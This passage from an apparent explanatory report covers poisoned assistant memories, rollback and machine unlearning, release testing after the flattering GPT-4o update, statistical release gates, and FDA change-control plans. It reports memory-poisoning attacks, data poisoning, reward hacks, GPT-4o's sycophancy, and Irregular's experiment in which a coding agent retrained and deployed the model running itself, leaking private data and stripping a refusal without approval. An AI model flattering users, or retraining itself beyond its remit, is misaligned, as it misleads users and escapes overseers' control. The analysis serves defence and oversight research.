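Here the last two chances cover all the later tasks in which the memory could matter. Laboratory studies measure these chances under conditions the researchers choose, while Microsoft's report counts attempts. Multiplying the chances by the number of attempts would be a mistake, because they involve different attacks on different assistants. MemGhost's 87.5% success rate applies to emails written by a specially trained model, and most companies that want an assistant to recommend them probably don't train a model to write their attacks.

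Several features of the experiments raise the attack success rates. The attacker's text always reaches the agent, the memory is often nearly empty, and the researchers make sure somebody later asks a relevant question. In real use, a false memory about one supplier has no effect until the user needs that kind of supplier. Real users may also notice a strange answer, whereas simulated users usually don't.

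Real attackers also have some advantages. They can try many versions of an attack, concentrate on the weakest assistant and wait for months. A low success rate would not be very reassuring if sending the attack is almost free. Hypothetically, if only one email in a thousand worked, a million emails would still corrupt a thousand agents.

The companies that run assistants could measure much of this directly. They could search stored memories for the wording of known attempts and count how many their systems had accepted. They could then compare their assistants' answers with and without those memories.

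## Can a bad update be undone?

A developer who finds a poisoned memory or a run of fake clicks must still repair the system that learned from them. The simplest repair is a rollback, which restores a version saved before the damage. The developer needs to have saved such a version and to have some way of knowing that it is sound. They also need a record of which interactions caused which changes, to work out how far back to go and what else to remove. Undoing the update fully also means reversing the system's effects on the outside world, many of which are irreversible.

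No test can prove that a snapshot is sound, because a test covers only the faults that somebody thought to look for. Once engineers have found a fault, though, they can check old snapshots for it fairly quickly. With 14 daily snapshots, they test one from the middle, then repeat the process among the older ones if it has the fault or the newer ones if it doesn't. Four tests are enough to find the last snapshot without the fault, if there is one.

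### When every snapshot is contaminated

Suppose a recommender saves a snapshot every evening and keeps the latest 14. Poison enters on day 3, and an engineer notices it on day 20. The oldest remaining snapshot is from day 6, so all 14 contain the poison. The last clean one was from day 2, and the system deleted it on the evening of day 16 to make room for a new one. A rollback is possible only if:

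time taken to notice the fault < time for which snapshots are kept

Here the engineer took 17 days, but the snapshots lasted only 14. Drift is harder to catch in time because it has no clear starting date, and a version from two weeks ago may be only slightly better than today's. As a precaution, operators can also keep one snapshot a month for a year. This adds only 12 files, although each is several terabytes for the largest recommenders.

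A rollback also discards what the system learned from honest users. If the engineer had noticed the poison on day 10, restoring the snapshot from day 2 would have removed all the learning since day 2, both good and bad. The engineer could recover the good part by replaying the log, which means training the restored version on the saved interactions without the bad ones. This works only if the company kept the log and can tell which inputs were bad.

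Even a perfect replay would not produce the system that would have existed without the attack. In the earlier example, bots made video A look unpopular and the recommender stopped showing it. Removing the bots' visits from the log corrects A's click rate, but the log still lacks the reactions of people who never saw A.

### Which systems have something to go back to?

Developers can usually restore earlier weights even if a system never stops learning, but they are less likely to have a snapshot that somebody has checked. ByteDance saves Monolith every day, and each of Cursor's training runs produces a separate file. OpenAI replaced the flattering GPT-4o update with an earlier version within days, whereas Microsoft took Tay offline. For the compressed models in *In-Cell Learning*, developers can recover the released file by rounding the weights, without needing a saved copy.

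Changes to memory are harder to undo, and products differ a great deal. In ChatGPT, the same fact can be stored in a saved memory, the memory summary, a chat, a file and a connected app. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* tells users to remove it from each one. The option "Don't mention this again" only makes ChatGPT refer to the fact less often. Some plans include a version history for saved memories, and an earlier help page, *Memory FAQ*, explained how to restore them by date.

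According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, deleting a chat in the Claude app used to remove its material from memory as well. In the current version, the user has to delete those memories separately. Users can also pause memory to prevent harm from a suspect memory while they look for it. They can export their memories as a backup, but Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* warns that importing is experimental and that Claude may not retain personal details unrelated to work.

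Developers who build agents on Claude get much better tools. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* explains that every change to a memory creates a separate version that later edits can't alter. A developer can recover the earlier text as long as that version is still stored. Anthropic's *Memory Versions* lists commands for retrieving and redacting old versions. Each session's record includes the agent's reads as well as its writes, so a developer who finds a poisoned note could look up the later sessions in which the agent read it and check what the agent wrote afterwards.

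OpenClaw keeps its memory in plain text files, as its *Memory overview* describes, so users can copy the whole folder at any time. A background process called dreaming moves material from daily notes into a long-term file. If OpenClaw's records mark a file as untrusted, OpenClaw no longer loads that file automatically and names the session that last wrote to it. But the record keeps only the latest write, which may have come after the one that caused the problem, so the user could investigate the wrong session.

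For Google's Gemini, Ohrimenko (2026), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, reports that users can delete single prompts as well as whole conversations.

| Product | What can remain after a deletion | Way back to an earlier state |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | The chat behind a deleted memory, or the memory behind a deleted chat | Version history for saved memories, on some plans |
| Claude app | Memories made from a deleted chat | Import of an exported copy (experimental); a full reset is permanent |
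| Agents built on Claude | Old versions, until the developer redacts them | Earlier versions of each memory |
| Gemini | Replies that drew on a deleted prompt | None described by Ohrimenko |
| OpenClaw | The memory files, if the user resets only the data derived from them | The user's own copies of the files |

### Notes made from other notes

Deleting an entry often fails to remove the information in it, because the system has already used that information to write something else. In one of Ohrimenko's examples, a user mentions living in Paris and later asks the system to remove that fact. Deleting the two messages that name the city leaves two later replies from which anyone could work it out. Ohrimenko found the same problem in ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot. Copilot referred to a sensitive fact even after the user had deleted it from the saved memories and Copilot had said it would not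 retain the fact.

Limiting how far back a model can read doesn't solve this. Ohrimenko gave a small model only the last five messages of a chat. By the eighth message it could no longer see the first, but it could see the fourth, which it had written with the first in view, and so the location appeared again. To delete a message m properly, a system has to remove:

Dep(m) = m, plus Dep(r) for every reply r that the model wrote with m in view

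The definition is recursive, so it also covers replies based on m, replies based on those replies, and so on. If the model reads the whole chat before every answer, deleting the first message means deleting every later reply, including unrelated ones. Ohrimenko's system, DeLLM, therefore gives the model only the most relevant messages and records which ones it used. This keeps the chains short enough that a deletion leaves most of the conversation intact.

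Agents have the same problem with summaries, stored results and learned procedures. *MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested six memory systems by deleting a stored item, correcting it, or changing a tool it depended on. Between 70% and 94% of the affected items remained available to the agent, and at least 92% of its later actions in the tests used information no longer valid.

The remedy is to withdraw every affected item at once, rebuild what can be rebuilt from sources that are still valid, and put back only what passes a check. This reduces the share of bad items in use to zero, but that follows from the design rather than the experiment, and it assumes a complete record of what the agent derived from what. The table gives a more informative result, the share of derived items that the method restored out of those it classed as potentially repairable.

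| Change to the original item | Tool-use tasks | Long-term memory tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 22.4% | 5.1% |
| Corrected | 45.1% | 33.1% |
| Tool changed | 36.5% | 17.0% |

The method skips repairs that aren't worth making, but the figures would be low anyway. Attempting every possible repair raised the highest figure only from 45.1% to 48.8%. Deletion does worst because many derived items can't be rebuilt without the deleted item. An agent therefore loses useful knowledge along with the bad, much as a recommender does when its engineers restore an old snapshot.

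An agent may fail to work out for itself which of its notes a change affects. If a user moves to another city, for example, a note about their commute is probably wrong too. *MEME* (Jung, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2026) tested six memory systems on updates of this kind, and they answered correctly only 3% of the time on average. Better prompts and wider searches did not solve the problem. An agent that kept its notes in files and ran on Claude Opus 4.7 partly solved it, at about 70 times the usual cost.

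### Is memory still easier to reverse than weights?

*RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026) recommends putting new information into memory first, because a developer can correct or delete a memory without retraining the model. Developers would change the weights later, less often, and only with regression tests, which check that a new version still does what the old one did. This is a proposal rather than an experiment, but the basic point is sound because, as Ding and colleagues observe, nobody can delete a fact from a model's weights the way they can delete a row from a database.

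The argument works best for a note that nothing else has drawn on. Once other notes have drawn on it, finding them all may be harder than restoring a model, which only requires the developer to swap one file for another. If somebody has saved a copy of the agent's whole memory, restoring that copy removes everything written since, so nobody has to trace which notes came from which. OpenClaw's users can do this. ChatGPT's version history covers saved memories, but ChatGPT also keeps information in other places.

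The original source of a bad note must also be deleted. OpenAI warns that if a user turns memory off and on again, ChatGPT may create new memories from the remaining chats, so a bad note could return after a successful rollback. A developer who can't find every copy can instead screen memories each time the agent retrieves them, as DriftGuard does.

Rolling back memory usually affects only one person or project, while restoring last month's recommender removes a month of learning for everyone. I expect memory to be easier to repair in products that keep full histories than in those that only offer a delete button. But full histories conflict with privacy, because users who ask for a deletion generally want the old versions gone too. As compromises, Anthropic offers a redaction command and OpenAI keeps logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days.

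### Removing poison from weights

If no clean snapshot of the weights exists, the developer can retrain the model from scratch without the bad data, but this may be extremely expensive. Machine unlearning is a cheaper alternative, meant to make a trained model behave as if it had never been trained on certain examples.

The best-known exact method is SISA, which Bourtoule and colleagues published in 2021. The developer divides the training data into separate shards, trains a model on each one and combines the models' predictions by vote. Each model is trained on its shard one slice at a time, with a checkpoint saved before every slice. To remove an example, the developer goes back to the checkpoint before the slice that contained it and retrains only that model from there, without the example. The result is exact because the other models were not trained on the example.

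With 20 shards, removing one example means retraining at most a twentieth of the system. Poison seldom consists of one example, though. If k bad examples fall at random into S shards, the average number of shards to repair is:

S × (1 − (1 − 1/S)^k)

With 20 shards, ten bad examples affect about 8 shards on average, and a hundred affect 19.9, so the developer has to retrain almost everything. Sorting the data by account would help, since one attacker's examples would then all be in the same shard. A more basic limitation is that each model learns from only a fraction of the data. That may be acceptable for a classifier, but a vote among twenty small language models is a poor substitute for one large model.

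Most methods for large models are therefore approximate. Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested eight of them under generous conditions. They gave each method the exact set of poisoned examples and up to 10% of the computing used in the original training. None completely removed the poison. The table shows some results for an image classifier after an attack that poisoned 2.5% of its training data to lower its general accuracy.

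| Repair | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 69.6% |
| Keep training on the clean data | 86.7% |
| SCRUB, which trains a "student" copy under a "teacher" | 84.2% |
| Keep training only the last layers | 63.8% |
| Retrain only the last layers from scratch | 43.3% |
| Run the training in reverse on the poisoned examples | 10% (chance) |
| Retrain fully without the poison | 89.2% |

Several of these repairs did more damage than the attack. Continued training on clean data looks nearly good enough here, but typically failed against attacks that change the model's answer only on inputs the attacker chose. Those attacks matter more for a deployed system because they don't lower its general accuracy, so nobody has an obvious reason to look for them. A standard privacy test, which checks whether an outsider can tell that an example was in the training data, also made most of the methods look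 successful when they weren't.

Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations. Poisoned examples move the weights further than ordinary examples do, so a small training budget can't move them back. They also move the weights in an unusual direction. If d is the change needed to undo the poison and g is the change that clean data produces, then:

progress = size of g × cosine of the angle between g and d

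When the angle is 90 degrees, the cosine is zero and clean training makes no progress, however large the steps. The angle was close to 90 degrees in a simple model where the team could measure it. They ran their main tests on an image classifier and on GPT-2, a language model from 2019, so the size of the effect could be quite different in current systems. *MUBox* (2025), a later study of image classifiers, similarly found that success varied widely with the type of attack. One method preserved accuracy when removing 2,500 poisoned examples but not when removing 5,000.

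In practice, developers rarely know every bad example, so even full retraining can fail. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* reports that after an attack on 1% of the training data, finding 80% of the manipulated examples was not enough for retraining to remove the fault. In a set of 50,000 examples, 100 of the 500 manipulated ones would remain, and the new model would learn the same fault from them. The votes experiment in the previous section supports the same conclusion.

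One exception is selective synaptic dampening, a method that shrinks the weights that matter much more to the bad examples than to the rest. It removed one common attack when the developers knew only 10% of the manipulated data. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) improved the method and reduced the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%. Retraining can't remove the attack in this case because the model learns it again from the bad examples the developers missed, whereas dampening directly weakens the weights behind it.

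Attackers can also slow down the repair. *Hard to Forget* (2021) describes users who submit data designed to be slow to remove, then request its removal, which ties up the company's computers.

Continuous learning also makes unlearning harder. Ding and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Yu and colleagues that unlearning depends on the order of a model's training stages. To match a model that never saw the bad data, the developer would need the full training history, which is very long for a recommender updated every few minutes. A more practical approach is to keep recent learning in a small add-on to the weights, so that the developer can discard the add-on without changing the main model.

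### Restoring an agent halfway through a job

Agents need another kind of rollback because something can go wrong in the middle of a task. Ding and colleagues distinguish between reverting what an agent has stored, reversing a half-finished task, and undoing an effect on the outside world, such as a payment. They count 27 works on rollback across all three, and consider research on undoing outside effects even rarer.

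Some researchers run an agent's tool calls as a database-style transaction, so local changes become permanent only if the whole job succeeds. Others use a design called a saga, which pairs each step with one that compensates for it. If an agent books a flight and then can't find a hotel, it cancels the flight. This works only if a compensating step is available, and even then the airline may keep a fee.

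Restoring a checkpoint can cause new harm. Suppose an agent pays a £500 invoice and crashes before recording the payment. When it restarts from the last checkpoint, its notes still list the invoice as unpaid, so it pays again. Conventional software avoids this by repeating the identical request, which the bank recognises as a duplicate. A language model may word the second request slightly differently, and the bank then treats it as a new payment. Ding and colleagues describe 2026 work by Zheng and colleagues showing that a restored agent can also reuse a one-time permission. The solution is to log every irreversible action and its result somewhere the rollback doesn't affect, and to give the restored agent the logged result instead of letting it repeat the action.

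It is unclear how well any of this works after a real failure. Ding and colleagues found no study that reported how often an agent recovers from corrupted memory or what resources recovery requires.

### What no snapshot restores

Restoring a system's earlier weights and notes can still leave much of the harm in place. A customer may already have read an email from a poisoned assistant, and another company's agent may have stored the assistant's message in memory that the developer can't reach. Code is particularly awkward because when a model learns to write insecure code, the suggestions that programmers accept stay in their projects after the developer replaces the model.

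People also change, as the experiment on X showed. A recommender restored to last year's weights would immediately start learning again from people whose habits the newer version had helped to form. If those habits were strong enough, these users' clicks could push it back towards the version the engineers had just removed.

A company can identify and warn the people who received bad advice or bad code if it records which version of the model and which notes were used for each answer. It has to keep these records, like snapshots, for at least as long as the fault goes unnoticed.

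## Would testing before release have caught these failures?

Testing before release can catch a fault only if the fault already exists and the test measures it. Testers would probably have found Tay's flaw if they had happened to type "repeat after me" before launch, and Grok's if they had tried its new instructions on a thread full of hate speech. But testing on launch day can't detect a recommender's drift over the following six months, because the drift hasn't happened yet.

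The GPT-4o update of April 2025 gives more reason to doubt that testing prevents such failures. The fault was there before release. OpenAI tested the model in several ways, and some of its staff noticed that something was wrong, but the company still released it.

### How a flattering model passed

When OpenAI trains a model for ChatGPT, it scores each reply using several reward signals, for example for whether the reply is correct, safe and likely to please users. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, along with changes to memory and fresher data. OpenAI said on 2 May that each change had looked beneficial on its own. The company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement).

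A small example with invented numbers shows how two harmless changes can combine badly. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on votes, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. Training favours the reply with the higher total:

total = (weight of main signal × main score) + (weight of votes × vote score)

| Weight of main signal | Weight of votes | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
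|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.76 | 0.78 |

Either adding votes or weakening the main signal, without the other change, still leaves the honest reply ranked above the flattering one. With both changes, the flattering reply ranks higher, so testing each change separately would not have revealed the problem.

OpenAI did test the combined model. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) is a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It describes how the company narrowed many candidates down to the few that scored best on intelligence and safety. In A/B tests, users preferred the replies of one candidate, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back the next day.

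The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone disagreed. One member told the Times that HH "felt off" because it tried too hard to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. Three employees said the team had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI described a vaguer warning. It said some testers felt the model was slightly off but were more concerned about its tone and style, and that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on testing.

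OpenAI's testers had only their impressions to weigh against favourable numbers. The company's release process had no test for sycophancy, although it had discussed the risk for some time and its competitor Anthropic had built such a test in 2022. OpenAI launched the update because users liked it, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

A bigger A/B test would not have helped, because the test measured whether people liked the model, and they did. More users would only have made OpenAI more confident in its mistake. The test also counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, the same kind of reaction that had just become a reward signal. Meta's proposal to use its model of heart reactions in a release gate has the same weakness.

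### The rollback and what followed

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. When one asked, as a joke, about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", it replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday OpenAI had decided that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. This quickly removed much of the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new faults.

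Review before release had failed to stop the flattering update, but having numbered versions still made the problem much easier to fix. OpenAI knew which update to remove and had a complete earlier model to restore. If users' votes had been changing the live model's weights every few minutes, OpenAI's engineers would first have had to work out when the flattery began.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the version OpenAI restored, a late-March model called GG, was also sycophantic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said publicly that "the last couple of" updates were too flattering. Going back further would have meant losing improvements in mathematics, science and coding. GG was therefore a snapshot but not a true rollback point, and hundreds of millions of people kept using it.

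OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour or personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even when they are hard to measure and A/B results look good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight, and run an optional trial phase before some launches for users willing to give feedback. The company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and said that future training would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

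Newer models seem to flatter less. OpenAI says GPT-5 reduced sycophancy by more than two-thirds compared with GPT-4o, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, which summarises an October 2026 Wall Street Journal report. Outside researchers have found that later models are less likely to reinforce delusions. These results describe the models' behaviour, so they don't show whether testers' doubts would now stop a launch that users liked. The commercial pressure continued. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT circulated a memo whose goals included raising the number of daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

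The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* reports that OpenAI tried to replace GPT-4o in August 2025, restored it for paying customers after protests, and set its final retirement for 13 February 2026. By then a California judge had agreed to combine 13 lawsuits over ChatGPT users who had killed themselves, suffered breakdowns or, in at least one case, killed someone else. The lawsuits don't establish that the chatbot caused these events. They are also weak evidence about the review before the April release, because the HH version was public for only a few days, while other versions of GPT-4o were public for well over a year.

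### Testing a system that changes every hour

OpenAI had released five major updates in about a year, which left weeks to examine each one. A recommender that updates every hour needs tests that can run just as often.

The cheapest is progressive validation, in which the system predicts first and learns afterwards. When a user opens a video app, the model estimates the chance of a click. The software records this estimate, waits to see what the user does, scores the estimate and only then trains on the example. Over T interactions, the average error is:

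average error = (1/T) × the sum of error(prediction by version t−1, what the user did at step t)

Every interaction is therefore a fair test, because the version that made the prediction had not yet trained on the outcome. *Ad Click Prediction* (McMahan, Holt and colleagues, 2013) describes how Google's advertising engineers used this method. They could use all their data for both training and testing, and scoring took almost no extra computation because the system had to make the predictions anyway. They compared models on the same traffic because click rates vary through the day, which can make an absolute score misleading.

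Progressive validation is good at detecting when a model suddenly starts predicting badly. It would probably miss the earlier example of a recommender that doubles football's share while still predicting clicks accurately. It would also count fake clicks as correct answers. The software scores each recommendation after the user has received it, so the method mostly detects failures rather than preventing them, unless engineers run it on a copy of the model.

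In shadow running, the software sends the new version copies of live requests and records its replies, while users see only the old version's replies. Engineers can then search the records for insecure code or unearned praise. Shadow running might well have exposed HH's flattery, if somebody had been looking for it. It can't show how people respond to the new version, because users never see its replies. In a long conversation the comparison soon becomes artificial, since each new message from the user answers the old version. An agent in shadow mode also can't send real emails or make real payments, so its later steps depend on a simulation.

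To see how users really react, engineers need a staged rollout, the gradual release that Google's handbook recommends. Giving HH to 1% of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users, or about five million people, would have limited the harm, but OpenAI would still have needed a reason to stop the rollout. HH had already done well with a small group of users, and the public complaints that changed the company's mind might have built more slowly if only 1% of users had the new version.

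A staged rollout ends once everyone has the new version, so to detect slower changes, a company can hold back a random group of users on the old version for months, as in the test for recommender drift described earlier. This also catches changes too small to show up between one update and the next, as the calculations below show. However, the groups influence each other. If the new version makes angry videos popular, creators will make more of them, and people on the old version will see some of them too.

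Each of these methods can supply the measurement for an automatic block, which stops an update when the measurement crosses a limit and keeps the last approved version in service. Cursor's Composer has such a block on its five-hour cycle. A computer can apply the limit at any hour and regardless of launch dates, but somebody has to choose the measurement, and a block triggered by falling user satisfaction would not have stopped HH.

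### How many interactions does a test need?

Suppose one output in a thousand is harmful and an update raises this to two in a thousand. To detect the increase, a developer gives the old and new versions to separate random groups and compares them. The approximate number of interactions needed in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the old rate and p₂ the new one. The number 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% of comparisons in which nothing has changed (the 5% level), and 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning it detects a true increase of this size four times in five. With p₁ = 0.001 and p₂ = 0.002, n is about 23,500. On average, the old version would produce about 24 harmful outputs and the new one 47.

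The next table includes smaller increases and rarer harms. The last column assumes a service that handles a million interactions a day and sends 5% of them, or 50,000, to the new version.

| Old rate of harm | New rate | Interactions needed per group | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2 in 1,000 | 23,500 | 11 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.1 in 1,000 | 1.65 million | 33 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 in 10,000 | 235,000 | 5 days |
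| 1 in a million | 2 in a million | 23.5 million | 470 days |

Even the easiest test takes 11 hours, so a system that updates hourly would produce ten more versions before the first result arrived. Testing several versions at once doesn't help, because they have to share the same 50,000 interactions. The developer could send half the traffic to the new version and finish in about 68 minutes, but half the users would then be using an untested model.

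A very large service can collect test data faster. Cursor Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, so 5% of its traffic would supply 23,500 interactions in under two minutes. Detecting a rise from one in a million to two in a million would still take 28 hours, far longer than the gap between versions of Tab.

These times are optimistic because they assume somebody can judge each output immediately. At a minute each, people would need more than 780 hours to check the 47,000 outputs in the easiest test. An automated judge is faster but makes mistakes. If it catches every harmful output but also flags 1% of harmless ones, the false alarms outnumber the real cases and the test needs about 182,000 interactions per group, nearly eight times as many as with an error-free judge. Repeated requests from one person also provide less information than the same number from different people.

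Some harms develop over weeks and appear in a person's condition rather than in any single reply. After GPT-5's release in August 2025, OpenAI analysed a sample of conversations and estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. That is about 560,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, though many of them may have been ill for unrelated reasons. If an update raised the rate by a tenth, another 56,000 people would be affected. A test comparing the old and updated versions would need about 2.4 million users in each group to detect that increase, and OpenAI has enough users to run one. But if the illness takes two months to appear, a one-week test would miss it however many users it included.

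### A thousand small updates

Frequent updates can also pass a gate because each one changes very little. Suppose each update multiplies the rate of harmful outputs by 1.01. Detecting an increase from 0.1% to 0.101% would take about 158 million interactions per version, so nearly every update would pass. After 70 updates the rate would have doubled, but detecting that by comparing version 70 with version 0 would take only 23,500 interactions per version. A gate should therefore compare each candidate with a fixed older version as well as the previous one. The experiments that tested agents' memories at several points in time used a similar comparison.

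Testing every update also produces false alarms. At the 5% significance level, about 5% of harmless updates will appear to make a difference, and half of those will appear harmful, so a service that makes 24 harmless updates a day would block one about every two days. Engineers who see this repeatedly may start to override the test. False alarms become much more common if engineers check a running test every few minutes and stop at the first bad result, because the usual calculation assumes that they check only once, at a sample size chosen in advance.

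*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) proposes a gate for agents that modify themselves. The base model stays frozen, and the agent may change only a small add-on and the versioned software around the model. Each change must pass a statistical test that remains valid whenever the developer checks the results, and all the changes share a fixed error budget.

Such tests are often built as a series of bets. The developer starts with a notional £1 and repeatedly bets that the new version is safe, at odds that would be fair, or worse than fair, if it were harmful. If the version is harmful, the chance of ever reaching £20 is at most 5%, however long the betting continues, so the gate can require £20 before release. To keep the total risk across all updates below 5%, the developer could allow 2.5% for the first, 1.25% for the second and so on. The first update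 would then need £40, the second £80 and the tenth £20,480. Other schedules raise the requirement more slowly, but if the updates never end, any schedule must eventually make the tests stricter and stricter.

The guarantee covers only the harm the gate measures. Sengupta also points out that a self-modifying agent helps produce the data and even the evaluator used to judge it, which violates the assumptions behind most such guarantees.

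### How strict should the gate be?

A repair is also an update, so slow testing before release delays repairs as well as mistakes. If OpenAI had tested its new system prompt for 11 hours that Sunday night, users would have had 11 more hours of flattery. Keeping the old version isn't always safe, as GG showed.

Supporters of light checks before release can also argue that live use reveals faults no laboratory test would find. OpenAI's tests missed the sycophancy, and the public noticed it within two days. The company still expects real use to expose subtle problems that its evaluations don't cover. *Position* goes further in arguing for what it calls agentic evolution. It argues that no finite training set can cover every situation a deployed model will meet, so models should improve during use without manual intervention.

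As with Composer's reward hacks, though, users mostly report faults that are obvious and annoying. A programmer who accepts insecure code may not discover the flaw for a year, and a person whose delusion a chatbot confirms may be delighted with the chatbot. Developers who release first and watch for complaints will mostly miss harms like these.

Some researchers therefore want a person to approve every change. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), the study by Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and colleagues mentioned earlier, a model edited its own weights to get better at mathematics. The Rio Times reports that the model could run itself up to 20 times to test an edit before submitting or withdrawing it. In one set of eight sessions, it submitted three edits and withdrew five. Three smaller versions of the model either made no edit or broke themselves. Self-testing evidently filtered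 out some weak edits, but it measured mathematics, and a model can get better at mathematics while becoming less cautious elsewhere.

Human approval doesn't guarantee that failures will be caught, since people at OpenAI approved HH. It also becomes a formality when new versions are produced very quickly. Yandex's recommender produces about a thousand versions a week, so a reviewer working day and night would have about ten minutes for each one.

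The two sides are easier to reconcile if repairs and new behaviour have different release rules. Engineers could switch off a feature or restore an approved version immediately and test the result afterwards, but anything that teaches the system something new would have to wait. The length of the wait should depend on how soon faults would show. An hour may be enough for a music recommender's latest weights, but it is far too short for a chatbot that gives marriage advice.

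### An update that no gate covered

All of this depends on the developer knowing that an update is happening. In September 2026 the AI security company Irregular published an experiment in which the developer didn't know. *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* describes a model, with weights stored on the organisation's own machines, that powered both an application and the coding agent that maintained it. The application translated plain English into an invented query language called kelp.

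The application initially got every kelp query in a held-out test wrong. The researchers told the agent that users were getting incorrect answers and asked it to fix the problem, without mentioning training. The agent had access to the application's code, the model's weights and training tools, and it could deploy a new model. It concluded that the model was at fault, trained it on kelp and deployed the new version. Because the application and the agent used the same weights, the agent had also replaced the model that would run its own future sessions.

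Agents were more likely to propose training when they had the tools and weights for it, and less likely when the application's code offered an obvious fix. Capable models proposed training even when nothing in the task or code hinted at it, though they sometimes failed to complete the update.

The new weights could contain private information as well as knowledge of kelp. TechRadar's *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction* reports that the researchers hid six fake pieces of private information in the training material. Without access to the original files, the updated model could reproduce three of them: an API key (a password for software), an email address and a home address.

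In another test, the researchers trained the model to refuse questions about certain fictional competitors, then told the agent that the application was refusing too much. The model wouldn't answer these questions directly, so the agent wrote a program that generated the answers as training examples. Training on these examples removed the refusal for every service that used the model.

These were controlled experiments in which the researchers gave the agent everything it needed, so they don't show how often this happens in real companies. A test of kelp queries alone would have passed the first update, which was designed to fix those queries. Somebody would have had to rerun the model's full set of safety tests to notice the leaked address or the missing refusal, and nobody had a reason to, because the agent appeared to be only fixing a bug.

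Irregular recommends separate controls on whether an agent may change a model and on how the changed model is evaluated and approved. Servers could enforce evaluation and approval by loading only weights digitally signed by the testing system, with the signing key kept where the agent can't reach it. The agent could still train a new model, but it couldn't release it to users by itself.

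## What does the law require of a system that keeps changing?

Most of the companies described so far decided for themselves how much to test an update, but companies that sell medical devices in the United States have less freedom. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews most AI devices before they go on sale, and the maker generally has to apply again before making a significant change. Because software could improve every month, the FDA lets makers get permission for some changes in advance. The European Union's AI Act has a similar arrangement. California and New York require much less. Developers of the most heavily trained models must publish a report when they substantially modify one.

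### Permission in advance for medical devices

A device maker can submit a predetermined change control plan along with the device, and the FDA authorises the two together. The FDA proposed the idea in 2019 and Congress wrote it into law in 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026).

Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024, reissued August 2025), a plan should describe each intended change and how often updates will happen. It should also contain a protocol for collecting data, retraining the model, testing the result and releasing it, with pass marks fixed beforehand. The plan should assess the benefits and risks of each change alone and of all the changes together.

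If a change is in the plan and the maker follows the protocol, the maker does not need to file a new submission. Suitable changes include retraining on more data of the same kind, accepting images from another make of scanner, and improving performance for a particular group of patients. The device must keep its intended use. The guidance is not binding, but if a maker departs from an authorised plan, the FDA may seize the device or seek a court order against its sale.

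One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is an intensive-care monitor that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The monitor's plan allows the maker to retrain the model to reduce false alarms, as long as the share of real emergencies it detects stays within a fixed margin of the original device's. If the retrained model turns out to predict instability before it starts, the maker needs a new submission to add that claim, because the plan contained no method for testing predictions.

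The FDA recommends comparing each new version with the original device as well as the previous version, which guards against the build-up of small losses described earlier.

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease. Fibresolve received a retrained model under a plan that the FDA had authorised with the original device. The new version had to meet the original targets for detecting the disease and for ruling it out, and no patient's data could appear in both the training and test sets. The model was locked, meaning it did not learn between updates.

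### Has the FDA authorised a device that learns by itself?

The guidance also covers devices that update their models automatically, which the FDA calls continuous learning. The maker has to state which changes will happen without human review and whether all devices will change in the same way or each will adapt to its own hospital. The FDA suggests limiting what automatic updates can do. It promises only to consider plans for such updates, and describes these devices as having "an additional degree of complexity".

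In late 2024, the FDA's Jessica Paulsen said the agency had not yet authorised any adaptive AI device, Healthcare Dive reported. In October 2026, *AEGIS*, a paper on monitoring medical AI, still described marketed devices as "generally locked". That suggests little has changed, although it doesn't rule out an exception.

Even plans for ordinary, supervised updates are uncommon. The FDA had authorised more than 1,500 AI devices by June 2026, according to *AEGIS*. RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* reports that 43 of the 794 devices authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%, had a change plan. The share may be rising. Twelve of the 86 authorisation records from the second quarter of 2026 mentioned a plan, according to *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026), a count by the consultancy Innolitics. But the plans mentioned may not all be newly authorised,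 so the two figures aren't strictly comparable.

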